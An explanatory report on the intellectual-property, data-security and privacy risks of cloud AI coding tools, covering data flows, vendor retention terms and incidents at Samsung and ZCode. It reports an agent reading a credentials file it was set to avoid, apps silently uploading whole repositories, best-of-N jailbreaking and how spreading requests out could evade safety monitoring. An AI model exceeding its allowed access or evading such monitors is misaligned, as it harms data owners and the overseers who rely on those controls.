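# Intellectual property, data security and privacy risks of cloud code-completion tools in companies

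## What are cloud code-completion tools, and why do companies worry about them?

Cloud code-completion tools suggest code to developers as they work. The suggestions come from a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text and code to predict what comes next. The model runs in a data centre, so the tool sends it pieces of the developer's code over the internet and shows the developer what comes back. GitHub Copilot made this kind of tool well known. Its competitors include Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and most of these products now do much more than complete code.

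Companies worry about these tools because they send company code to computers the company does not own. Many firms already store their code with an online host, but a coding tool sends code out all day, often to more than one outside company, and the code reaches a kind of system that can learn from text and later reproduce it. The tool also brings in code whose origin the developer cannot see.

Few programmers now work without such tools. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide and found that 90% were using coding agents, the most independent type of tool, at work at least once a week between May and July 2026. JetBrains sells programming tools, but it reweighted the answers to correct for respondents' familiarity with its products. The figure counts developers, not companies, and does not distinguish tools that employers bought from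 tools that developers signed up for themselves.

### How a tool produces a suggestion

The oldest and simplest feature is inline completion, which suggests code in the editor as the developer types. In an example from a tutorial in Visual Studio Code's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, the developer writes a comment asking for a function that adds a list of numbers, types the function's first line, and pauses. A moment later, the rest of the function appears in dimmed text. The developer presses Tab to accept it or Escape to dismiss it.

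During that pause, an extension, a small program inside the editor, collects the code around the cursor and snippets from other files the developer has open, according to GitHub's *Application card* for the feature. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow* also lists file paths, the project's structure and the programming language. Together, these make up the prompt, which is everything the tool sends to the model in one request. The prompt first goes to a proxy, an intermediate server that GitHub runs in Microsoft's Azure cloud and that blocks attempts to manipulate the system, and then to the model.

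The model receives the code before and after the cursor and writes a suggestion to fit the gap, a technique called "fill-in-the-middle". Filters then check the suggestion for offensive content and insecure code. If the customer has switched on the public-code filter, it also blocks or labels suggestions that match publicly available code. The dimmed text appears only after these checks.

Copilot can also predict the next edit. If a developer adds a parameter to a function, it may propose matching changes wherever the file uses that function. To do this, it needs the developer's recent edits as well as the current text.

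Suggestions change the file only when the developer accepts them, which GitHub presents as a safeguard. This does help developers keep unwanted code out of the file, but it doesn't stop the tool from sending their own code to the provider. The tool normally sends the surrounding code automatically to generate each suggestion, so the code has already left the machine even if the developer rejects the result.

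### Chat and coding agents

In a chat feature, the developer asks a question in ordinary language, such as why a test fails or where the program checks a password. The developer may paste code into the question, and the tool may add more. When a Copilot user types "@workspace" in the chat, the extension searches the project for relevant code and adds it to the prompt (Microsoft, 2025). The prompt can therefore include code from files that the developer has not opened that day.

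A coding agent goes further by reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps with little supervision. A developer might ask it to fix a bug and come back half an hour later to find changes in a dozen files. DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, defines agent mode in its *Survey Questions* as AI working in the background, "possibly making changes without direct oversight". Each step usually needs a new prompt containing whatever the agent has just read or its last command printed, so the developer who set the task does not choose every piece of text that is sent out.

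DORA also lists a "collaborative" mode, in which a person uses AI to make broad, coordinated changes across the code. The boundaries between modes are loose in practice, since one product often offers all of them and a developer may switch between them within an hour. Among the AI users in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), slightly more worked with coding agents than with chatbots. If a company approved a "code completion" product a few years ago, the tool sold under that name may now be able to read the whole project.

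### Who handles the code

A single code suggestion can involve up to five parties. The developer types the code, the employer usually owns it, the vendor sells the tool, the model provider runs the language model, and a cloud host supplies the computers.

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, sells Codex and also runs the models behind it. GitHub is the vendor of Copilot, but its customers can choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Gemini models run on Google's cloud, and Claude models run at Amazon Web Services, Google and Anthropic itself. A developer who picks a different model from a menu may therefore change which companies receive the code, probably without thinking about it.

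The company that developed a model does not necessarily receive data from the people who use it. For example, Copilot offers Kimi K2.7 Code, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI developed and whose parameters anyone can download. GitHub and Microsoft run their own copy in the United States, and GitHub says that no prompts go to Moonshot. A GitHub feature still in preview also lets organisations connect Copilot to their own account with Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon or another supplier, in which case they have to read their contracts with both GitHub and that supplier.

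The type of subscription matters as much as the product. An individual holds a personal plan, free or paid, under consumer terms, while an organisation holds a business plan under a commercial or negotiated contract. Where the code goes can also depend on the plan. GitHub serves inline suggestions from Azure for its Business and Enterprise plans, but sends prompts from Free and Student users to models at Fireworks AI, a separate hosting company.

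Business and personal plans also differ in who makes decisions about the tool. On a business plan, an administrator can set rules for everyone. For example, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5, one of the Claude models in Copilot, to check for harmful use, and business customers do not get that model until their organisation enables it. On a personal plan, the developer makes such choices alone. If the developer uses that plan for work, the employer's code goes to a vendor with which the employer may have no contract. The employer cannot see the account's settings and may not know that the account exists.

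### What a company has to protect

A code base contains several kinds of valuable or sensitive material, and exposure does different damage to each.

Most of the code is copyrighted, so a competitor who sees it still has no right to copy it. A trade secret, however, loses its protection once it becomes public. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret, such as a pricing formula or the settings of a manufacturing process.

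Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to a system. Developers leave them in source files even though they shouldn't, and anyone who finds one can use it until the company notices and replaces it. Personal data also ends up in these files, often through test files or error logs copied from a live system, and privacy law gives the people it describes rights over what happens to it.

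Companies do not have the right to share some of the code they hold. A consultancy may hold a client's programs, and a manufacturer may use a supplier's code under a licence that forbids showing it to third parties. Sending such code in a prompt can break a contract, even if nobody outside the vendor reads it.

The harm from one careless prompt depends heavily on which lines of code it contains, because a company can change a leaked password in minutes but has no way to replace a trade secret.

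### Two directions of risk

These risks all concern what companies send out in prompts, but the suggestions they receive also carry risk. A model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training data almost word for word, which researchers call memorisation, and those passages may belong to someone else. They may, for instance, come from a project under a copyleft licence, an open-source licence that requires anyone who distributes a derived work to do so under the same terms. A developer who accepts such a passage could unknowingly bring that obligation into a commercial product.

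GitHub includes both risks in its list of Copilot's limitations. It warns that the tool can expose sensitive information "if not used carefully", and says there is a low but real chance that a suggestion will match code in the training set. Security flaws in suggested code are a separate problem because they concern whether the code is safe to run, not who may see it or who owns it.

The risks in the two directions need separate remedies. Sending less code to the vendor does not stop a model from reproducing a copyrighted function, and a public-code filter does not keep a password out of a prompt. But if a vendor trains its models on customers' prompts, code that leaves one company might in principle be suggested to another. In 2023, people feared this possibility most.

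### The Samsung incident

The concern became widely known through an incident at Samsung Electronics in March 2023. The three employees involved used ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, rather than a code-completion tool, but two of them used it much as developers now use the chat window in an editor.

*Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* (Jeong, 2023), published in the magazine *Economist Korea*, first reported that Samsung employees had entered company information into ChatGPT. Samsung had been blocking ChatGPT at work. On 11 March its semiconductor division lifted the block and told staff not to enter private information. In less than twenty days the company identified three cases. One employee pasted in the source code of a program that downloads data from a database of facility measurements and asked ChatGPT to fix an error. Another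 entered the code of a program for identifying yield and defective equipment and asked for a more efficient version. (Yield is the share of chips that work, a number chipmakers guard closely.) A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, transcribed it with another app, and asked ChatGPT to write the minutes.

Samsung first responded by limiting each question to 1,024 bytes, enough for perhaps 25 lines of code. It planned to investigate the employees, warned that it might block ChatGPT again, and considered building its own AI service.

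The widely reported ban came about a month later and applied to a different part of the company. Kim (2023), in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*, reported that it covered the division that makes phones and home appliances. The semiconductor division, where all three cases had occurred, cut back its use of such tools but did not ban them entirely. According to Jeong, the phone division had never allowed its staff to use ChatGPT, so the memo seems to have widened an existing ban more than it created one. It added Google's and Microsoft's chatbots, and Samsung also told employees not to type company information into such tools outside work. Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*, reported that employees who violated the security policy could be dismissed. Amazon had already warned its staff about confidential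 information, and several large banks had restricted or banned such tools.

What happened to the code after it reached OpenAI is much less clear. Samsung acknowledged in the memo that engineers had uploaded internal source code, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Japan Times (2023). Jeong wrote that the code had become training data, but offered no evidence beyond OpenAI's general practice. Gordon noted that OpenAI said at the time it could train on what people typed into ChatGPT, so the code may have entered a training set, but this does not establish that it did. None of these reports shows that a model learned the code, that ChatGPT repeated it to another user, or that a competitor obtained it, and the memo described disclosure to other users only as a possibility. The reports cannot rule out these outcomes either, because neither Samsung nor the journalists had any obvious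 way to inspect OpenAI's training data. It is also unclear how sensitive the material was, since Samsung declined to comment.

OpenAI did not announce a setting that let users keep their conversations out of training until late April 2023, after the three cases. It also promised then to opt business subscribers out automatically. The distinction between personal and business plans, which is now so important, was only just taking shape for ChatGPT when the Samsung employees pasted in their code.

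Samsung had called its restrictions temporary, and it has since reversed them. In June 2026, after a pilot with about 2,500 employees, the phone and appliance division introduced ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. TechBriefly (2026) reported that the semiconductor division, which was already using Claude, opened access to ChatGPT the same day. Later that month, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced a business plan for all of the company's staff in Korea and for the phone and appliance division worldwide. The plan includes Codex, so Samsung's engineers can again give OpenAI's models their source code, now with the company's permission.

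## What data leaves the developer's machine?

The Samsung employees chose what to paste into ChatGPT, whereas a coding tool selects most of what it sends automatically. How much it sends depends largely on the feature in use. Inline completion needs only fragments of a few files, but indexing can upload a whole project, and an agent may send almost anything it can read.

### One completion request

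According to Salva's *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, besides the code around the cursor and snippets from open tabs, the prompt that Copilot's extension sends can include material from related files in the project and the web address of the repository (the project's store of files). The file names and paths in the prompt can be revealing even without any code. For example, the path clients/northbank/fraud_rules identifies a client and the work the company does for it.

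The extension sends the prompt over HTTPS, which encrypts it so that outsiders on the network can't read the code. The service that receives the prompt has to decrypt it, because the model needs readable text. The employer may also be able to read the prompt on its way out. Many firms route their staff's internet traffic through their own proxy, and Microsoft notes that such a proxy can intercept the request before it reaches GitHub's proxy.

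GitHub's proxy then checks the prompt, though Microsoft and GitHub have described its handling of personal data differently. Microsoft says Copilot filters out names, addresses and identification numbers before the prompt reaches the model. Salva mentions a check only on the replies, which GitHub cuts short if they contain email addresses, IP addresses or credentials. Salva was writing when Copilot ran only OpenAI's models, so GitHub may have added the prompt filter since. Neither Microsoft nor Salva says how often the filters miss something, and a filter on GitHub's servers acts only after the data has left the developer's machine.

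Other vendors also route requests through their own servers. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, requests pass through Cursor's servers, where the tool assembles the final prompt, even when a company uses its own account with a model provider.

### What the tool reports afterwards

After a developer accepts or dismisses a suggestion, the tool can report that choice to the vendor as telemetry, which is data about how people use a product. Copilot sends telemetry and prompts in separate requests. GitHub compares models by measuring how often suggestions appear, how often developers accept them and the quality of the edits, so its telemetry must cover at least those events.

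Usage data can also contain code. The "interaction data" that GitHub says it may collect to improve its models includes suggestions that the developer accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, comments, file names, the repository's structure, and how the developer navigates the project. An accepted suggestion with the developer's corrections is part of the company's program. heise's *Only with opt-out* reports that this collection does not apply to Business and Enterprise plans.

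Microsoft's *GitHub Offerings*, the terms for customers who buy Copilot through Microsoft, defines prompts as the code and context sent to GitHub "to generate suggestions". Data sent later to report that a developer accepted a suggestion seems to fall outside that definition, so a contractual promise about prompts may not cover it.

### Indexing a whole project

The tool needs more than the open tabs to answer a developer who asks where the program checks passwords. It may use semantic search, which finds code by meaning rather than exact words and requires an index of the project built in advance.

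Visual Studio Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace* describes how Copilot currently indexes code. If the repository is already on GitHub, GitHub builds the index itself. If the code is on another host or only on the developer's disk, Copilot can upload the files to GitHub to make them searchable. The index leaves out images, other binary files and anything listed in .gitignore, a file that names material to keep out of the project's recorded history. The upload feature is off by default, and on a business plan an owner has to enable it. GitHub usually updates an existing index within seconds of the start of a new conversation.

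In *Securely indexing large codebases* (Stribling), Cursor explains how its index used to work. When a codebase was new to Cursor, the tool uploaded every file, split the files into chunks, such as single functions, and converted each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To detect later changes, it computed a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does. It then computed a hash for each folder from the hashes inside it, up to the top of the project. If the top hash on the developer's machine matched the one on the server, nothing had changed. If not, the tool followed the mismatches down to the edited files and processed only those.

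To search the code, Cursor converted the question into an embedding and looked for the nearest stored embeddings. The server then returned disguised file paths and line numbers, according to a Cursor description quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The developer's machine read those lines from disk and uploaded them again so that the model could answer.

Cursor has since dropped this system. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), Cursor removed the section on embeddings from its documentation on 8 July 2026 and reduced its list of data flows from three to two. In the company's forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, staff explained that models had become so good at ordinary text search that the semantic index no longer helped much. Cursor now keeps a search index on the developer's disk. The code that a search finds can still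 go to the model, but Cursor no longer needs a server-side index of the whole project. A company's assessment of the earlier system in spring 2026 would therefore have been out of date by the summer.

### Can someone turn embeddings back into code?

If a vendor stores embeddings, they may expose the developer's code, even though nobody can read a program in a list of a thousand numbers. Researchers have recovered text from such lists using a technique known as embedding inversion.

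Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested one such attack on three embedding models, including commercial ones from OpenAI and Mistral. They trained a program on pairs of web passages and their embeddings. Given a new embedding, the program generates a candidate text, compares that text's embedding with the original and revises the text, up to five times. With OpenAI's model, it recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

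The attack did worst on code. On a 100-point scale of similarity to the original, reconstructed code snippets scored between 47 and 68, while ordinary prose scored above 87 for every model. This is only mildly reassuring, because all the samples were 60 to 80 characters long and the results do not cover whole functions. The attack program was also trained on web passages, and an attacker who trained one on code might do better.

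Newer attacks also need less preparation. The one introduced in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) works on any embedding model without separate training for each. It recovered sensitive information from more than 80% of the Enron company emails it was tested on, whichever model had produced the embeddings. However, *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) surveys the published methods and finds that, besides the stolen vectors, all of them require either access to the embedding model or a leaked set of texts with their embeddings. An outsider might struggle to get access to a vendor's private model, but an intruder already inside the vendor's systems might find both the model and a set of texts with their embeddings. It would be prudent to protect an embedding store as if it held the code itself.

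### What agents add

An agent can read files that the developer hasn't opened. If asked to add error handling to a payment service, Copilot's agent might search for payment code, trace which functions call it, look up the related configuration and test files, and read whatever seems relevant. In a small project, it can read everything. According to Visual Studio Code, every match from a text search becomes part of the conversation, even if the agent never opens the file. A search for "password" could therefore put passwords from a dozen files into the prompt.

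Agents can access more than source code. GitHub (2026) gave Copilot's agents access to any open terminal, the window in which developers type commands, and let developers share browser tabs with them. A terminal may show customer records from a database query or an error log from a live system. Agents can also connect to outside services, such as a company's issue tracker. These services receive the agent's requests, and the data it fetches from them can go into the prompt. Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance* treats these connections as separate services, each with its own location, so a review of Cursor alone does not cover them.

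Some agents run on the vendor's computers instead of the developer's. Cursor's cloud agents, for example, need a copy of the repository, which Cursor encrypts, stores while the agent runs and then deletes.

Restrictions on what an agent may read do not always hold. Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Impossible to hide secret*, studied 446 Reddit posts about security and privacy problems in AI coding tools. One user reported that Copilot read an .env file containing credentials, even though they had set it not to. The researchers reproduced the problem by asking Copilot to fix a database connection. After two follow-up prompts, it read the file and tried to change it. Reddit complaints cannot show how often this happens, but the reproduction makes this one hard to dismiss as a user's mistake. Other gaps are by design, such as Copilot's access to files listed in .gitignore while the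 developer has them open.

### How much of a repository could go in a month?

This example uses invented numbers to give a sense of scale. One developer works 20 days a month on a repository of 1,000 files with 4,000 tokens each (tokens are the words or parts of words that models process), or 4 million tokens in all. In the first column the developer uses only inline completion, and in the second only an agent.

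| | Inline completion | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Requests per day | 400 | 200 |
| Total tokens in a month | 16 million | 160 million |
| Total compared with the repository | 4 times its size | 40 times its size |
| Different files involved | 100 | 400 |
| Largest possible share of the repository | 10% | 40% |

The totals are large because the tools send the same text repeatedly. As the developer types, each completion request differs from the last by only a few words. An agent usually sends the whole conversation so far with every step, including the files it has already read and the output of its commands. As a result, much of the data it sends is not source code.

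The last row matters more for confidentiality. It shows the number of tokens in the files involved as a share of the repository (400,000 / 4 million, or 10%, for inline completion). This is an upper limit, because the tool may send only parts of each file. But ten developers working on separate files could together send the whole repository through inline completion alone, and an upload for indexing could send nearly all of it on the first day. Even 10% may be the part a competitor would most like to see, since developers spend their time on whatever the company is building now.

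### The ZCode case

All of this assumes that a tool behaves as its vendor describes. In *Inside ZCode*, the developer ferstar (2026) reports that in September 2026 he found a 313 MB encrypted archive of a commercial project he was working on, with a record of 564 failed attempts to upload it. The archive was in a folder belonging to ZCode, a coding app from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). He took the app apart and found that it packaged the developer's project in the background and tried to send it to storage at Alibaba Cloud.

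About 87% of the archive's contents came from the project's Git folder, where Git, the version-control program, records past changes. That history can be more sensitive than the current code because it can contain passwords that developers saved in a file and later deleted. Those passwords still work unless someone has replaced them.

The large archive never left his machine because it exceeded a size limit (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ для программистов тайно отправлял их проекты в облако*). *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (Stan, 2026) reports that the server did accept a snapshot of a public repository with 538 files, about 15 KB compressed. Another blogger wrote that he had seen at least three files uploaded. The upload mechanism clearly worked, but this evidence does not establish that a company's private code reached Z.ai. Smaller private projects may well have been uploaded,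 since ferstar found nothing to suggest that the app treated them differently.

Z.ai apologised on 18 September and traced the uploads to its repository indexing feature, which supported saved checkpoints and a "Repo Wiki" describing the project. Stan (2026) reports in *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* that creating a wiki page could trigger an upload and that the feature had been on by default for a time after launch. Three days later Z.ai published the app's source code and announced that version 3.14.0 had removed Repo Wiki and disabled the creation and upload of snapshots. ferstar confirmed that the upload code was gone.

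Z.ai also said that it had not used the data for training. Of the two outside bodies it brought in, one found the storage area empty and the other confirmed its deletion. An empty storage area does not show whether anyone had opened or decrypted the files beforehand, and TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) noted that neither the full audit reports nor any account of such access had been published.

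ZCode's privacy policy covered the text, files and code that users submit in a conversation, but did not mention that the app also copied the whole project in the background. Turning off two settings in the app did not stop this copying. A customer who read the policy and turned off both settings could reasonably have thought that only the conversation was leaving the machine. Antipov reports a similar case from July 2026, in which xAI's Grok Build assistant sent whole repositories with their history, even for tasks that did not require reading the code.

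Network monitoring could have exposed the ZCode uploads, because the app sent the archives straight to Alibaba's storage instead of through Z.ai's own servers. It would not have revealed their contents, because ZCode encrypted each archive before sending it and only Z.ai held the key. Even a company proxy that decrypted the HTTPS connection would have seen only encrypted archives. ferstar could list the contents only because the app had left a readable inventory on his disk.

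## What may the vendor do with the code it receives?

The contract with the vendor largely determines what happens to a prompt after it leaves the company. The vendor may train models on the code, store it, let its staff read it, or keep it under a court order. A promise about one of these uses does not cover the others. For example, a vendor that never trains on customers' code can still keep a copy for 30 days, during which an employee might read it or a court might demand it.

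Some business customers therefore ask for zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term that bars the vendor from storing prompts and outputs after serving the request, with stated exceptions. ZDR became the subject of a public dispute in 2026, when Anthropic stopped offering it for its most capable models.

### Terms by plan

The table compares four coding tools. The storage periods for Copilot's business plans come from *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* (2025), a blog post by Microsoft employee jorgebalderas. The Cursor rows give its 2025 terms, from before SpaceX bought the company and renamed the tool Grok Build.

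| Tool and plan | Does the vendor train on the code? | How long does it store prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Free, Pro, Pro+ | Yes, unless the user opts out | GitHub's 2026 announcement gives no period |
| Copilot Business, Enterprise | No | Completions and chat in the editor: no storage. Other uses: 28 days. Coding agent logs: life of the account |
| Claude Code, personal plans | Yes, unless the user declines | 30 days, or up to five years if the user allows training |
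| Claude Code, business plans and API | Not without explicit permission | Usually 30 days; ZDR for eligible customers, with limits for Fable and Mythos models |
| Codex, ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus, Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the conversation, then usually up to 30 days |
| Codex, ChatGPT Business, Enterprise | Not unless the customer opts in | Depends on the plan and the organisation's settings |
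| Codex through OpenAI's API | Not unless the customer opts in | Usually up to 30 days; ZDR for approved customers |
| Cursor, Privacy Mode off | Yes | No fixed period |
| Cursor, Privacy Mode on (the default for teams) | No | Model providers: no storage. Cursor: some code, for certain features |

The vendors of Copilot, Claude Code and Codex may train on code from personal plans unless the developer objects, but they need the customer's agreement to train on code from business plans. Cursor instead relied on a setting called Privacy Mode, which individuals could also turn on.

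Storage terms can vary within one product. Under Copilot's business plans, GitHub keeps no prompts from the editor, but it keeps the coding agent's session logs for as long as the account exists and data on how developers use the tool for two years. If a company approved Copilot because GitHub keeps no editor prompts, quite different terms apply once its developers start giving tasks to the agent.

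The choice of model can also override the plan's data retention rules. When a developer uses Claude Fable 5, Anthropic may store prompts from Copilot's editor that GitHub would not have kept.

### Training on personal plans

On 24 April 2026, GitHub began training its models on the prompts developers write and the suggestions they receive on Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, unless they opt out in their privacy settings. Developers who had already refused to let GitHub use this data for product improvements stayed opted out. GitHub had earlier trained on data from Microsoft employees and found that developers then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages, though it gave no figures.

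GitHub says it does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the files in storage. But when a developer on a Pro plan edits code in a private repository, the code that Copilot sends to produce suggestions, including the part around the cursor, counts as interaction data, and GitHub may train on it.

The change also excludes interaction data from "enterprise-owned repositories". That should protect some employers whose staff use personal plans at work, but the announcement does not define the term. The exclusion might not cover a small firm without an enterprise account, or company code that a developer has copied into a personal repository.

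When a user opts out, GitHub stops collecting the data "from that point forward", according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, but this does not undo earlier collection. Until then, the user grants a training licence to GitHub and its affiliates, which include Microsoft. GitHub says it will not give the data to outside model providers for their own training, and that it uses filters to detect and remove sensitive data. It does not say how well those filters detect trade secrets, which may look like any other function.

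Washington State University responded by tightening its rules for personal plans. Its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* forbids using these plans on institutional code unless the user has turned off training and obtained written approval in advance.

Anthropic had made a similar change in August 2025. It asked users of Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, including those who used Claude Code, to choose whether it could train on their new chats and coding sessions. The setting was on by default. If a user agreed, Anthropic could keep the data for up to five years instead of the usual 30 days. The change covered old conversations only if the user resumed them, and it did not apply to business plans or the API, which customers use to call the model from their own software.

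In both cases an employee with a personal plan can make a decision about the employer's code. A model that memorises the code could later reproduce it for someone else, but even if it doesn't, the employer has already lost control over one copy.

### What zero data retention leaves out

ZDR usually applies to particular services, and a coding tool may use several. For example, according to its API documentation, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse, or longer if the law requires it or it needs them to prevent harm. ZDR keeps the customer's prompts and replies out of these logs.

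Other features store data even for customers with ZDR. Uploaded files remain until the customer deletes them or they expire. OpenAI's agents service keeps its saved state until the customer deletes it. If an agent connects to an outside service, that service's retention policy applies to whatever the agent sends there. OpenAI may also hold encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours on the machine that runs the model, to handle repeated text faster.

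Even the strictest version of ZDR has a legal exception. OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any image that its classifier flags, so that a person can review it. This exception should rarely affect source code.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced a storage requirement for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic has since extended the requirement to versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both.

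Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires the company to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers the models. This changed little for personal plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations, but organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn storage on before they could use Fable.

Customers could limit the effect by using separate workspaces. A bank might allow Fable in one workspace, with storage, and use older Claude models under ZDR in another. The two could not share a workspace, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* rules out ZDR wherever the new models are accessible. Amazon or Google stored the data of customers who bought Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, and Anthropic stored the data of those who bought directly.

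By default, Anthropic's employees cannot read these conversations. If an automated system flags one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires longer storage. Flagged content can stay for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. The exception for flagged content could matter a good deal to developers of security software, since legitimate work on vulnerabilities may resemble an attack.

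Anthropic adopted the rule because some misuse is visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. A system that checks each request and then discards it may miss this attack, as well as a thief who uses a company's stolen credentials to send ordinary-looking requests.

This is a good argument for comparing requests over time, but a weaker one for 30 days in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic never claimed detection required exactly that period. The argument also doesn't settle who has to hold the data, which became the main difference between Anthropic and OpenAI that August.

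### OpenAI's alternative

In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero data retention (ZDR) would dislike its data-log requirement. It also saw a danger to its business if competitors did not adopt a similar rule.

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI accepted that safety systems had to look at related requests together. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. But OpenAI said it could find such patterns without giving its staff access to the prompts.

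For customers with zero data retention (ZDR), the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. Automated software checks it and, if it finds a risk, sends OpenAI the category and severity of the alert but not the text. The customer gets the full alert, can investigate it, and may share the conversation with OpenAI to appeal a decision. In a second version, OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.

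However, the API documentation gives OpenAI more discretion than the August announcement suggests. After notifying a particular customer in writing that a model is no longer eligible for ZDR, OpenAI may store that customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. Human reviewers cannot access these logs unless the law requires it. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it can instead allow its staff to read content that the classifiers flag.

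The two companies' positions were therefore closer than their announcements made them appear. Anthropic required every customer who wanted to use Fable to accept storage, whereas OpenAI offered ZDR more widely but reserved the right to withdraw it from individual customers. A company that depends on ZDR would benefit from asking how much notice it would get before a withdrawal and whether it could keep using the same model while it objects.

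### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

News of Anthropic's own alternative leaked the day after OpenAI's preview, and the company announced it on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) keeps the 30-day record but lets the customer hold it. Anthropic said it had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks that could not easily let another company hold their data.

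Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with ZDR for their own internal applications. Anthropic extended this arrangement to Fable 5.2 in November but can change or withdraw it. Some companies that build products on Claude can offer the same option to their business customers, so a firm that buys a Claude-based coding tool has to ask which terms the vendor has obtained.

Anthropic began rolling out Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 23 November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). Two days later, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that EFS was in public beta. Eligible organisations could use it through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come, and Anthropic had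 also promised support for Claude Code. When developers run Claude Code through Amazon's or Google's service, it follows that service's retention setting.

Personal subscribers do not get the same choice. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that the June rule would still apply to non-enterprise subscribers who use these models.

### Who holds the logs, and who reads the alerts?

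Suppose a developer at a bank asks Fable to repair a payment function. Under the June rule, Anthropic or the cloud provider keeps the function for 30 days, and Anthropic's approved reviewers can read it if the system raises an alarm. Under EFS, the bank can keep the record in its own cloud storage, encrypt it with its own key, and have its own staff investigate any alarm.

The alarm arrives as a "Safety Case", a report that contains neither the prompt nor the reply. The bank's security team can load the report into the system it already uses to monitor other threats, then look up the conversation in the bank's own storage. Help Net Security observes that the customer now has to handle the alerts, which may suit a large bank with a trained security team better than a software firm with 50 employees.

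Customers must opt in to each of these protections separately. For example, a company could hold its own encryption key without moving the records into its own storage, or use its own storage without asking for fully automated review. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage and data transfers.

With either company's system, the vendor's software still has to read the code. As The Batch puts it, "our employees can't see it" and "our systems can't see it" are different claims, because software cannot look for an attack in text that it cannot decrypt. Holding the key gives the customer a means of control and a record of the key's use. *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that, for Anthropic's separate key-management feature, the customer's cloud provider logs every operation Anthropic performs with the key. Such a log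 shows that the vendor's system used the key, but not the results of its analysis of the text.

On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the EFS monitoring and the data stays within that provider's environment. This may help a company that already trusts Amazon or Google with its code. Two customers with the same Claude model and safeguards can therefore have different companies processing their prompts.

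Anthropic has not said how long a period its automated systems examine at once. An attacker could avoid notice by spreading requests out if the period is short, but a longer period gives the monitoring software access to more of the customer's code. In August, The Batch found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its design or the exact criteria for calling an activity unsafe.

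### How customers responded

Some large customers restricted Fable even after Anthropic had announced EFS. On 14 September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported the restrictions and described growing "paranoia" that AI companies could learn from their customers' intellectual property.

*AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用，微软借机争夺企业客户*, a Chinese-language account of that report by 李, says the three companies reacted differently. Nvidia limited Fable to less sensitive tasks, such as work on open-source software, and used its own Nemotron models for core business, such as monitoring its supply chain. Justin Boitano, a vice-president at Nvidia, said ZDR should be on by default.

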